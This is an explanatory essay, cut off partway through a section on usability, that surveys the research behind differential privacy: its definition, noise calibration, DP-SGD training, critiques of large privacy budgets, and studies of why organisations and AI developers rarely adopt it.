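# Why differential privacy stayed out of everyday data practice, and whether AI developers will train with provable data protections

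## What differential privacy guarantees, for statistics and for trained models

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published statistic or a trained model reveals little about any one contributor to the data. An organisation obtains it by adding enough random noise to hide whether any single contributor took part. If the data are plentiful, this noise can be small enough to leave the overall pattern intact. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the idea for databases. A trusted server computes the true answer to a question, adds noise from a carefully chosen distribution, and returns only the noisy result.

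Specialists rate differential privacy very highly, yet few organisations use it day to day. In *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) call it the gold standard for releasing statistics but concede that it "has not achieved widespread adoption in everyday data use". Their paper comes from Google, one of the first companies to deploy it. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), also from Google, calls it the "gold standard" too and reports that attempts to apply it to complex real-world models are "still few and far between". In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned the noise that differential privacy requires from new Census Bureau statistics.

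AI developers now face a similar decision about their training data. Language models can reproduce passages of the text they learned from, which researchers call memorisation. Training with differential privacy puts a provable limit on memorisation, but developers have so far used it only in scattered cases.

### The definition

The guarantee is a property of a procedure, not of a dataset. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them holds one extra record. Specialists call such a pair neighbours. A randomised procedure M satisfies differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

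Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The bound holds with the pair in either order, so any output M produces with that record is almost as likely without it, and vice versa. Someone who sees the output therefore learns little about whether the record was there, let alone what it contained, however much that person knows from other sources. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) point out in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* that the procedure must be randomised except in trivial cases, because a fixed calculation always gives the same output for the same data.

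The number ε (epsilon), or privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. One record can multiply the probability by at most about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. The same bound limits an attacker who tries to work out from the output whether a given record was in the data. The attacker can err by concluding that an absent record was there or by missing one that was, and ε prevents both error rates from being small at once. If δ is negligible and the two rates are equal, each must be at least about 27 percent at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the minimum is about one in 22,000, which barely constrains the attacker.

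No theorem determines the right value of ε. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls the choice "a social question" and says it is harder because a person's privacy losses accumulate over a lifetime of analyses and databases. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, analysts usually choose an ε below 1 for simple database statistics, while deep learning researchers accept values up to 10.

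The other parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for the bound to fail. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, it would expose one person on average, so Ponomareva and colleagues repeat the standard advice to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. The usual noise-adding procedures fail less severely, because a somewhat larger ε still holds where the stated one does not.

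So far "record" has stood for whatever the guarantee protects, which is called the privacy unit. Someone has to choose that unit, which could be a person, a record, a device or a stretch of text, and the choice greatly affects how much protection a given ε provides. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a developer who protects individual training examples at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴, when each user may have supplied up to 20 examples. For all of a user's examples together, the standard conversion gives ε = 40 and δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶. Since e^40 is more than 10^17, the user has in effect no guarantee, although the developer can truthfully advertise ε = 2.

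The noise a result needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that one privacy unit can change it. A count of patients has a sensitivity of one, because an extra patient changes it by one. A total of incomes has infinite sensitivity, because an extra income could be any size, until the analyst caps what each person may add, which practitioners call contribution bounding. A high cap requires heavy noise, but if the cap is low, it cuts off the largest values and distorts the total.

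### A worked example: noise on a count

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) uses the sickle cell trait to show why exact totals are unsafe even for large groups. Suppose an attacker knows that a certain Mr. X is in a medical database. The attacker asks how many people in the database have the trait, and then how many people not named X have it. If the answers are 100 and 99, Mr. X has the trait. A rule against questions about small groups would not prevent this, because both groups are large.

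Under differential privacy, the database adds noise to each answer. For a count, which has sensitivity 1, the standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε and standard deviation √2/ε. This distribution peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Range that holds 95 percent of published values, true count 100 |
|---|---|---|
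| 1 | about 1.4 | 97 to 103 |
| 0.1 | about 14 | 70 to 130 |

This noise satisfies the definition with δ equal to zero. The probability density of publishing a value x is proportional to e^(−ε|x − count|). If one person leaves and the count drops from 100 to 99, |x − count| changes by at most 1, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The attack on Mr. X now fails because the attacker is looking for a difference of 0 or 1 between two noisy answers, and at ε = 1 the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 2.

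The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the count. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 is a serious error in a count of 100 people but negligible in a count of 100,000. National totals therefore lose almost no accuracy, while counts for small places and small groups become much less accurate.

Repeated releases weaken the protection. An attacker who could ask for the same count 100 times, each time with fresh noise at ε = 1, could average the answers and bring the standard deviation down to 0.14, which all but reveals the exact figure. Under basic composition, the ε values of successive releases from the same data add up, as do the δ values, so those 100 answers have a total ε of 100. Ten different counts at ε = 0.1 each have a total of 1. The values don't add up across separate groups. If a table counts people by county and each person lives in only one, the whole table has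 the same ε as a single cell. Dwork and Roth stress that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy whatever the technique. Adding up the privacy losses is called privacy accounting, and it allows ε to be treated as a budget across releases.

Once a noisy result is released, no calculation on it can weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as the calculation doesn't use the raw data again. Analysts can therefore round the published counts, combine them or feed them into another program. Training a model under differential privacy depends on this property.

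### Training a model with noise

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient for each one, which is the change in the parameters that would most quickly raise the error on that example. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

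*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents what is still the standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each example's influence at every training step. The paper explains that training normally and adding noise to the finished parameters does not work, because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the final parameters of a complex network, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. Each step of DP-SGD runs as follows.

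1. The program draws a random batch, in which every example in the dataset has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a threshold C, the program shrinks it to length C; otherwise it leaves the gradient alone. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.3 passes through unchanged.
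4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every coordinate of the sum, with a standard deviation of σ times C. The developer chooses σ, the noise level.
5. It divides the noisy sum by the batch size and updates the parameters.
6. It computes the privacy loss of the step and adds it to a running total. The developer stops training before the total passes the chosen budget.

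Clipping is contribution bounding applied to gradients. One example can change the sum by at most C, so each step becomes a noisy sum of known sensitivity, much like the noisy count above. Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, to keep it stable, but there they can clip the average. Clipping the average doesn't limit how much each example contributes, so DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient separately.

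The main obstacle was accounting for the total privacy loss. If the losses of 10,000 steps simply added up, the total would be too large to be useful. Random sampling helps, because an example that appears in only 1 percent of batches loses roughly a hundredth as much privacy per step. Abadi and colleagues also tracked the distribution of the loss in finer detail than earlier proofs, and showed that the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. In their example, each batch holds 1 percent of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training lasts 10,000 steps, so it uses each example about 100 times. The best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34 for this run, and theirs gives ε ≈ 1.26. The noise and the resulting model are the same in both cases, so a reported ε is an upper bound on the loss, which a better proof may lower.

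The guarantee covers the whole sequence of noisy gradients, and because the program builds the finished model from those gradients alone, it covers the model too. It also covers anything anyone later does with the model, including asking it questions, inspecting its parameters or training it further on other data. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the training method, has the parameters and controls the rest of the training data.

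Differential privacy limits the chance that a model will reveal a memorised training example. Suppose one example contains a random nine-digit number that occurs nowhere else. A model trained without that example has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the number in a single guess. If the developer uses ε = 2 with the example as the privacy unit, a model trained with it has a chance of at most about seven in a billion, plus δ. Removing duplicates or filtering outputs may also make such leaks rare, but neither gives a bound that holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

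### What the guarantee leaves unprotected

Differential privacy bounds only the risk that a person's participation in a dataset adds, so it does not hide facts about the world. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurer raises his premium after a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study has harmed him, but it would have harmed him equally had he refused to take part, so under the definition it has not leaked his information. Many people find this unsatisfying. *Centering Policy and Practice* (Cummings and Sarathy, 2024) describes a dispute over aggregated census data that allow accurate guesses of a person's race from a surname. Defenders of the definition see a public statistical relationship there, while others see a violation of privacy because they are concerned with the total risk to a person, including the part that exists whether or not that person participates.

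The guarantee also doesn't cover what people type into a finished model. Ponomareva and colleagues note that when someone runs a model on private data, the output will generally be sensitive too, for example when a model changes only the style of an image. A company that pastes its contracts into a chatbot gains nothing from differentially private training unless the developer later trains on those contracts with the same guarantee.

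The guarantee also doesn't cover data that reach the model outside the private training run. If a developer trains a model on web text in the ordinary way and then adapts it to hospital notes with DP-SGD, the guarantee covers only the notes. Smaller gaps are easy to overlook. Ponomareva and colleagues list the tokeniser, which learns from data how to cut text into pieces, and the trial runs used to pick settings such as the clipping threshold. If either uses the private data and the developer doesn't count the resulting privacy loss, the stated ε is wrong.

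The stored data also need separate protection. Near and Darais (2023) warn in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee for that dataset. The guarantee also doesn't cover consent, so a developer can train on text that its writers never agreed to share and still report a small ε.

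### The record since 2006

The Census Bureau was the first to apply differential privacy, using it for data on Americans' commuting patterns in 2008. Google applied it to usage reports from its Chrome browser in 2014, Apple to data from its phones in 2016, and Microsoft to Windows usage data in 2017. Google used it again for its Covid-19 mobility reports in 2020, and the Census Bureau released the first detailed 2020 census data under it in 2021. For trained models, Abadi and colleagues published the training method DP-SGD in 2016. Google announced a keyboard model with a formal privacy guarantee in 2022 and released VaultGemma, a language model trained entirely with differential privacy, in September 2025. Cummings and Sarathy also list Uber, Singapore's government technology agency, the Wikimedia Foundation and Israel's health ministry as adopters of differential privacy.

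These are prominent names, but the list is short for two decades, and much of it comes from a few large technology companies and one statistical agency. When NIST issued its final guidelines in March 2025, it described the technology as relatively mature but said that a lack of standards could still hinder its use.

Fifteen months later the Census Bureau had to stop using differential privacy. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order covering the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, took effect on 4 June. "Disclosure avoidance" is the agencies' name for methods that keep published figures from revealing individuals. The order forbids "noise infusion", which protects data through random changes, for any statistical product. The preferred alternative is coarser figures, such as rounded numbers and wider age bands, and agencies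 may withhold figures as a last resort. The text does not mention differential privacy, but The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the bureau's leadership reads the ban as covering all formally private methods, along with the older practice of swapping records between places. That reading is hard to avoid for differential privacy, because a method must use randomness to meet the definition. Statistics already published will not change, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

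There are three main explanations for so thin a record, and they lead to different expectations about AI.

One explanation for differential privacy's limited use is that the guarantee does not fit ordinary data work. Amin and colleagues argue that anyone who applies it must first settle the messy privacy questions it was supposed to make unnecessary, such as who counts as one contributor and how much data each may add. If they are right, AI developers will find these questions even harder to settle, because text from the web rarely comes with a list of the people it concerns.

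Another explanation is that differential privacy was too hard to use. The methods required rare expertise, the software was immature, and neither managers nor the public could tell what a given ε meant for them. If so, adoption should grow as tools and standards improve, and AI laboratories, which employ many of the relevant experts, should be among the first to benefit.

The remaining explanation is that the people who decide whether to use differential privacy had little incentive to do so. Using it reduces accuracy, costs money and draws complaints from data users, while the protection goes to data contributors, who seldom notice whether they have it. If this explanation is right, better software would change little, and AI developers would adopt provable protection only where leaked training data harmed them more than providing the guarantee did, or where customers refused to buy without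 it.

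## The view that the guarantee does not fit ordinary data work

Dwork and Roth wrote in 2014 that differential privacy could open confidential data to accurate analysis without clean rooms, usage agreements or restricted views. Amin and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that this promise "remains unfulfilled in practice". Earlier papers had listed the difficulties that projects run into. Amin and colleagues argue that these difficulties are so common because of the definition of differential privacy itself.

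Because differential privacy's definition covers the worst case, an analyst needs a hard limit on what any one person could add to the data, a complete record of everything anyone computes from the data, and a fixed rule for what counts as one person's contribution. Ordinary data rarely come with any of these. Someone has to supply them by judging which risks matter, a judgement the mathematical guarantee was supposed to replace.

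A fair objection is that every way of protecting data raises the same questions. Drechsler (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Government Agencies*, notes that any protection strategy, from coarser geography to withholding data altogether, implicitly trades accuracy against privacy, and that differential privacy makes the trade explicit. This is a good defence of differential privacy against rival methods, but not of its original promise. Making the trade explicit may even help explain why the method has been so little adopted. A statistical office can publish rounded tables without deciding how much one person may add, but under differential privacy it must decide this before publishing anything.

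### Capping what one person can add

Suppose an analyst wants to publish the mean yearly spending of 1,000 people, and the number of people is public. If the analyst caps each person's spending at $10,000, one person can change the mean by at most $10. At ε = 1, the noise in the mean then has a scale of $10, or a standard deviation of about $14. A cap of $200 reduces the scale to $0.20, but everyone who spent more counts as having spent $200, so the mean comes out too low.

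The size of the underestimate depends on the highest spenders. For example, two groups might each have 980 people who spent $100 each. The other 20 people spent $5,000 each in group A and $300 each in group B.

| Cap | Scale of the noise at ε = 1 | Group A before noise (true mean $198) | Group B before noise (true mean $104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10 | $198 | $104 |
| $200 | $0.20 | $102 | $102 |

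The low cap is the better choice for group B, where it adds $2 of bias and removes nearly all the noise, but it makes the figure for group A badly wrong. The two datasets are identical after capping, so no one can tell from the published figure which of the two errors it contains. Amin and colleagues say that real data usually has long tails, with means and maximums often far above the median, so analysts should expect something closer to group A.

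An analyst who looks at the data to choose a cap breaks the guarantee. If the cap is the largest amount in the data, $9,312, anyone who learns the cap learns exactly what one person spent. Most data-driven caps reveal less, and Amin and colleagues accept that leaving the choice out of the privacy accounting may be reasonable in many cases. But they object that deciding what is reasonable takes a human judgement about risk, which the formal bound was meant to make unnecessary.

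Researchers have an answer to this part of the problem. Amin and colleagues themselves credit Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar's 2019 work on choosing settings privately, and newer algorithms that don't need precise bounds. In a simple version, the analyst uses ε = 0.5 for a table of how many people fall into each spending band. Each person is in only one band, so this 0.5 covers the whole table, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8, small enough to tell 20 big spenders from none. The analyst uses the remaining 0.5 for the mean, which then has twice the noise it would have with the full ε = 1.

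For a single figure about a thousand people, this works with a tolerable loss of accuracy, but the trade-off remains. Each big spender in group A moves the mean by $5, so any procedure that hides one of them must either blur the mean by roughly that much or trim their recorded spending. The analyst faces the same trade-off again for every further column that needs a cap.

Surveys are harder still, partly because agencies give each respondent a weight equal to the number of people in the population they represent. Adding someone with a weight of 5,000 changes a weighted count by 5,000 instead of one. The noise has to fit the largest weight that could occur in any possible dataset. Drechsler explains that this maximum is hard to find because agencies adjust the weights after collection to make up for people who did not answer, so changing one record can change the weights of others. Some agencies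 also fill in missing answers by copying them from similar respondents, so one person's answer can end up in several records.

To cap what each person adds, the organisation must also know which records belong to whom, and private selection cannot provide that information. The organisation therefore has to keep email addresses, account numbers or device identifiers attached to the data. Under data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs, it should delete them. Amin and colleagues write that, in the extreme case, the identifiers must stay with the raw data for as long as the dataset exists.

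Even then, the identifiers may not match people. Someone who opens a new private browsing session for each embarrassing website looks like many different visitors. Because the system caps each visitor's contribution separately, people who take the most care over their privacy get the weakest protection.

### Keeping accounts while exploring

Researchers who study differential privacy usually assume that the analyst already knows what to compute. Amin and colleagues describe a more familiar routine, in which the analyst runs dozens of queries to understand the data, decide what to filter out and correct mistakes in the code before settling on a question. If 50 such queries share a total budget of ε = 1, each gets 0.02, and the noise added to a simple count has a standard deviation of about 71, which is enough to obscure the counts for most subgroups.

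The alternative is to give every query enough privacy budget to be useful and only record the running total, hoping to reduce it later. Amin and colleagues estimate that, even with the refined methods of adding up privacy losses, one analyst working normally could reach ε = 50 or more in a single session, a bound so large that it rules out practically nothing.

Statistical agencies face the same difficulty over decades. Drechsler counts more than 150 articles and books that have used the 1940 US census since its release in 2012. An agency that answers researchers' questions under a fixed privacy budget must guess how much to reserve for future questions. If it reserves too little, it will eventually have to close the data permanently.

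An agency could let trusted researchers explore the raw data on its premises and spend privacy budget only on the results they publish. Drechsler sees the appeal but warns that this still leaks information, because researchers choose their final model based on what they saw in the raw data. They also get only one draw of the noise, so a team that has worked for months and found strong support for its hypothesis might see the noisy result contradict it, with no budget left for another attempt. Of the replies Amin and colleagues give to their paper's three cases, the one on exploratory analysis has the least support. They cite one theoretical treatment, by Cynthia Dwork and Jonathan Ullman in 2018, and call practical solutions critical to the technology's success.

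Drechsler concludes that an agency's only sensible course is to publish a differentially private copy of the individual records, which anyone could then query without limit. A group of Spanish privacy researchers has long argued that differential privacy performs worst at this task. In the latest version of their argument, *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) compare releasing records to answering a separate question about each individual, which requires an enormous amount of noise. They think differential privacy is best suited to answering queries, a use that Drechsler rules out for agencies.

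If both objections hold, differential privacy suits only a list of statistics fixed in advance and computed from a very large dataset. The better-known deployments, such as the census tables and Google's mobility reports, are roughly of that kind.

Privacy accounting can also fail because of figures that nobody thought of as releases. Amin and colleagues give the example of a storage system that reports the size of a dataset to the nearest terabyte. For some pair of neighbouring datasets, one extra record changes the rounded figure from 4 to 5. The output "5" is then certain with the record and impossible without it, so no finite ε covers the release, and a strict account must report an infinite privacy loss. It would be sensible to ignore the figure, but that requires a principle for deciding which releases are harmless, which differential privacy was supposed to provide.

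Differential privacy is little help in assessing releases that already exist. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis that draws on four years of anonymization work at a large company, observes that data owners often begin by asking how risky their current practices are. They can't use differential privacy to find out, because it is a property of the procedure that produced a release, and they may have only the output.

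### Whether a weak bound still protects people

Defenders of large budgets reply that a system with a poor ε can still stop every attack anyone is likely to try. The Spanish critics answer that a formal guarantee was attractive because it spared publishers from testing each release for leaks, which older methods of protecting statistics required. With a large ε, they argue, publishers have to test anyway, so the guarantee loses this advantage.

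Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez go further and say that any ε above zero calls for such tests, which is too strong. A standard measure of an attack is its advantage, the share of members it correctly identifies minus the share of outsiders it wrongly identifies as members. In *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) apply a bound of e^ε − 1, which exceeds 100 percent, the largest possible advantage, once ε is above about 0.7. The attacker's minimum error rates give a tighter limit. At ε = 1 these are about 27 percent each, so the advantage is at most 46 percentage points, while at ε = 8 it can reach 99.9. The objection therefore holds at ε = 8, a common value in machine learning research, but not at ε = 1.

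The best evidence for the defenders comes from Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They tested five defences without formal guarantees on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each defence they trained 64 models and attacked 500 planted examples of the kind models memorise most readily, such as mislabelled pictures. One defence trains its final model only on synthetic images, yet the attack identified 72 percent of the planted examples used in training while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of those left out. DP-SGD, tuned for similar accuracy and with so little noise that it gave almost no formal guarantee, leaked less than any of the five.

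Differential privacy's definition guards against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) suggests that a large epsilon can still protect against practical attacks because a real attacker has to guess at those other records, and this uncertainty makes any one record harder to detect.

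Other results, however, suggest that a large ε may offer little protection. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack that uses a model's internal workings on models trained at several privacy budgets, and concluded that the benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". Drechsler gives a starker example of a survey whose five questions allow 108 combinations of answers. The agency counts the people in each combination, adds noise at ε = 8.6, the value used for the Census Bureau's commuting map, and turns the counts back into records. Each count has a 99.96 percent chance of staying unchanged, and the "protected" file has a more than 96 percent chance of matching the original in every record. Yet Drechsler also cites simulations in which conventional measures of risk stayed small at ε = 1,000.

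These findings are compatible. The ε of a DP-SGD run is an upper bound that allows for an attacker who sees every noisy step of training. That bound can be loose, so a run with a large ε can still have substantial noise. A count at ε = 8.6 receives almost no noise, so its high ε reflects real exposure. No one can tell from a large ε alone which case applies.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that ordinary training techniques balance privacy and accuracy better. On CIFAR-10, their unprotected model reached 67 percent accuracy and gave an attacker an advantage of 64 points. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off connections during training, and a penalty on large parameters raised accuracy to 72 percent and cut the advantage to 10 points. DP-SGD at ε = 8 cut the advantage to 9 points but lowered accuracy to 44 percent.

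The comparison is weaker than it looks. Attack scores of this kind average over many examples, so, as Aerni and colleagues point out, a procedure that reveals whether one chosen person is in the data but protects everyone else would pass such a test. The DP-SGD models were also poor examples of the method. They reached only 50 percent accuracy with almost no noise, whereas Aerni and colleagues reached 88 and 91 percent with better techniques and similarly meaningless guarantees.

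Clipping and noise seem to protect a model's training data even when the formal guarantee is weak, at least for small image models. Amin and colleagues anticipated this defence and asked what the mathematics is worth if an organisation ends up relying on tests. It is still worth something, because it produced the method that did best in those tests, but the organisation can no longer claim protection against attacks that nobody has tried.

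Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, who criticize differential privacy, recommend a form of k-anonymity, which limits to one in k the chance that an attacker links a released record to the right person. That limit is easy to interpret whatever the value of k, but it can fail when releases overlap. Suppose a woman is one of ten indistinguishable people in a hospital's table and one of ten in an insurer's. If she is the only person in both groups, anyone who holds both tables can pick her out. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez acknowledge this weakness and accept that no other model handles repeated releases better than differential privacy does.

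### Changing what counts as one contributor

An organisation that can't protect all of a person's data together can apply the same formula to a smaller unit, often the data from a limited period. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2021) describe how Apple, which reportedly used ε = 14 for iPhone data, added up privacy losses within a day but treated different days as unrelated. If a phone used the full ε = 14 every day for a month, the losses would add up to 420. For Chrome, Google added up losses only for values that had not changed since the last report. In both cases the data still concern the same person, and they consider these rules more harmful to privacy than the large values of ε.

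In *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, Khavkin and Toch (2025) review 140 sources, 42 of which concern actual deployments. They report that a LinkedIn system for marketing analytics uses a more elaborate unit of protection, one user per analyst per month. Ten analysts who used it for a year would have 120 separate budgets for information about the same member.

For some Safari statistics, Apple's guarantee covers one event, such as a website visit. Khavkin and Toch note that this amounts to a guarantee per user per day, because each device sends only a limited number of events a day. They are right, but the daily ε is the ε of one event multiplied by the number of events, and the count resets each day.

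Protecting single records is common in machine learning, and it works well if each person supplies only one. If a dataset holds a year of someone's heart-rate readings, hiding any one of them achieves little, because the others reveal the same health condition. A guarantee per cookie or per device has a similar weakness, since it treats each identifier as a separate person when one person may have several.

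Label-only protection goes furthest, treating everything about a person as public except one fact, the label, such as whether they bought a product. If 95 percent of people with a given set of public traits have the same label, a model can learn that pattern under a strict guarantee, and anyone who knows a person has those traits can then guess the label with 95 percent confidence. Under the ordinary definition, this is a legitimate statistical discovery. But how plausibly the person can deny the label then depends on how strongly the traits predict it and hardly at all on ε, so someone has to study the correlations before calling the release safe.

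Protecting a smaller unit is sometimes sensible. Many people would be content to hide which websites they visited without hiding that they use a browser. Amin and colleagues grant that a smaller unit may match what people expect of a particular system. However, someone has to judge whether it does for each new deployment.

### What this view implies for AI training

None of these authors forecasts what AI developers will do, so the implications for them are an inference. In one respect, model training suits differential privacy better than everyday analysis does. The developer can plan the long computation in advance, and gradient clipping applies the same limit to every example's gradient, whatever the example contains. Choosing that limit still means trading bias against noise, but the developer chooses only one limit instead of one for every column.

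The accounting problem also arises in the work around the training run. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues tried to train a small model until it stopped improving, at a target of ε = 0.1. The noise needed and the length of training depended on each other, so it took them six attempts to get close to the target. The six runs had a combined ε of about 0.94. A developer can avoid this problem by stopping when the privacy budget runs out, as DP-SGD allows. But building a large model also involves trial runs, filtering rules and decisions about which data to mix, much of which resembles the exploratory analysis that Amin and colleagues describe. If they are right, developers will tend to report an ε for the final run alone. And if a company has already trained a model on the same text without differential privacy, a strict account of everything done with that text has no useful bound.

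Developers would also probably choose whatever privacy unit is readily available in the data. For web text, that means a document or a fixed-length passage, and how well this protects a person depends on how their information is spread across the web. Person-level guarantees should appear mainly where data are linked to user accounts and each user contributes little, as with phone keyboards. Better software would do little to change this pattern. A general-purpose model trained on web text with a small ε for each person, counting the privacy loss from preparatory work, would be strong evidence against the view.

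## The view that it was too hard to use and its numbers too hard to read

If differential privacy stayed out of everyday practice simply because it was too hard to use, people can fix that with time and effort by improving the tools, training more experts and making the numbers clearer. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who wrote the thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, holds this view, and so do most of the researchers who have watched people try the tools. Their evidence comes mainly from four small studies published in 2023 and 2024.

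### What analysts hoped to gain

The most hopeful findings come from companies that had never deployed differential privacy. For *Lessons Learned*, Garrido, Liu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 people at nine companies in Europe and the United States. Nineteen were analysts or data engineers, and five were data stewards, who decide which colleagues may see which data.

Waiting for data frustrated many of the analysts. At the large companies, they asked for a new dataset about once a month and usually waited one to two weeks. If the data was in another country, the first request could take nine months. One company's analysts made 5,073 such requests in 2021, and its stewards rejected 5.6 percent of them. Once an analyst had access, little except company policy prevented misuse.

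Differential privacy could shorten the wait by letting analysts see noisy summaries of a dataset before they apply for it. Most of the analysts liked the idea, and all but one said a dashboard of such summaries would help. For work that could tolerate some error, they wanted about 98 percent accuracy on average. That is less demanding than it sounds, because at ε = 1 a count of 150 or more stays within 2 percent of the truth about 95 times in 100. At ε = 0.1, the count has to be at least about 1,500 for the same accuracy.

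Garrido and colleagues also compared 12 software tools against ten requirements. None met all ten, but most of the functions missing from one tool already existed in another. The researchers concluded that closing the gap between theory and practice "is primarily an engineering problem".

Their own interviews give reasons for doubt, because the analysts described obstacles that better software would not remove. The analysts estimated that only about 30 percent of their database queries computed aggregates such as totals and averages. The rest fetched individual rows, which differential privacy cannot return intact. Analysts looked at raw rows because the data often contained mistakes. Those who investigated product faults or prepared some kinds of financial figures could not accept any noise, and one explained that in the job "you are not allowed to be wrong".

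The study's interviewees had never used differential privacy, and only two were even loosely familiar with it, so the researchers explained it briefly before asking whether it would help. Ten of the 19 analysts and all five stewards worked for the same company, and the carmaker BMW funded the research. One company that had looked into using differential privacy decided that it "was more expensive than doing nothing". Garrido and colleagues reply that this company overlooked the hidden cost of its slow access process. They may be right, but they did not measure that cost.

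### What happened when people tried the tools

In *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners*, Ngong, Stenger and colleagues (2024) tested four free Python tools with 24 US data practitioners, half of whom already understood differential privacy. Six people used each tool. Everyone had an hour for three tasks on invented data about a restaurant: count the visits on each weekday, add up the time visitors spent there, and find the average time. The researchers set the total privacy budget at ε = 1.2.

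| Tool | Tasks finished | Quality of the finished work | Usability score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPrivLib | All three, by all six users | Every total and average broke the guarantee | 64 |
| Tumult Analytics | The count by all six, the others by some | All correct | 58 |
| PipelineDP | The count by all six, the others by some | Mostly correct | 55 |
| OpenDP | Nobody finished the total or the average | All correct | 38 |

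Users gave DiffPrivLib the highest score, although all six made a mistake with it, including the three who knew differential privacy well. The totals and averages required a cap on each visitor's time, which the users did not handle correctly. DiffPrivLib asks users to state the sensitivity but does not check that the data stay within it, so no error message appeared. The results looked like protected statistics, and in a real release the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.

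OpenDP blocks such mistakes, but its users got little done. They got stuck 79 times and recovered only 22 times, partly because the error messages referred to Rust, a programming language most users did not know. Tumult Analytics came closest to being both safe and usable. It prevents violations, and its commands resemble those of Spark, a data-processing system many analysts already use.

The choice of tool mattered more than expertise. People who knew differential privacy recovered from 64 percent of their difficulties and novices from 57 percent, while the rate ranged from 28 percent with OpenDP to 88 percent with Tumult Analytics. This is the best evidence that better design would help, but only six people used each tool, so the researchers ran no statistical tests. They also supplied a handout and a tutorial, which participants found more useful than the tools' own documentation. Results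 from an hour with unfamiliar software are also weak evidence of what a trained team could do in a month.

A simpler interface does not remove the decisions users have to make. In *Don't Look at the Data!*, Sarathy, Song and colleagues (2023) watched 19 people use DP Creator, a point-and-click prototype for non-experts. Nine were social science researchers and ten looked after research data archives. The participants understood that several statistics had to share one privacy budget, but many did not see why they had to enter a range for each variable.

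The tool calculates sensitivity from the range of values the user enters for a variable. One participant entered a wide range for income, thinking this would hide the incomes better. A wider range adds noise, which makes the statistic less accurate without strengthening the privacy guarantee. Another participant had worked with similar data for a month but could not remember whether a key variable ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The participant guessed far too high, and the resulting chart was unreadable. In a real project, a second attempt would have used more of the privacy budget.

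Sarathy and colleagues suggest fuller descriptions of each variable, practice on artificial data, and a default release of basic facts such as the number of records. These would prevent some of the errors. With a good description, analysts would know how a variable is coded, and they can set a range for age because they know roughly how long people live. But they don't know the highest income in a dataset in advance, so the difficulty that Amin and colleagues describe remains for variables like income.

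The participants came through the network of OpenDP, the project that makes DP Creator, and some of the researchers had helped design the tool. The participants were probably friendlier to the technology than most people, but they still thought the tool was better suited to releasing summary statistics to the public than to exploring data or checking published research.

### Who has to approve it

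An analyst who has mastered the software still needs permission to use it. Panavas, Sarker and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating the Landscape of Differential Privacy*, interviewed 18 US practitioners who had worked on real deployments, and later checked their findings with five more. The paper describes a five-stage process. Experts first explain differential privacy to the organisation. The people who know the data then tell the experts what it contains and how others will use it. The experts add the noise, everyone checks whether the results are still good enough, and the organisation publishes them. A problem at any stage can send the project back to an earlier one.

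At several of these stages, people who understand the mathematics have to persuade people who don't. One interviewee said policy staff, who make the final decisions, are "the least equipped" to make them. A manager described comparing graphs of privacy and quality and picking a threshold that looked about right. Others said they lacked the time to make good charts, or that every audience wanted a different one.

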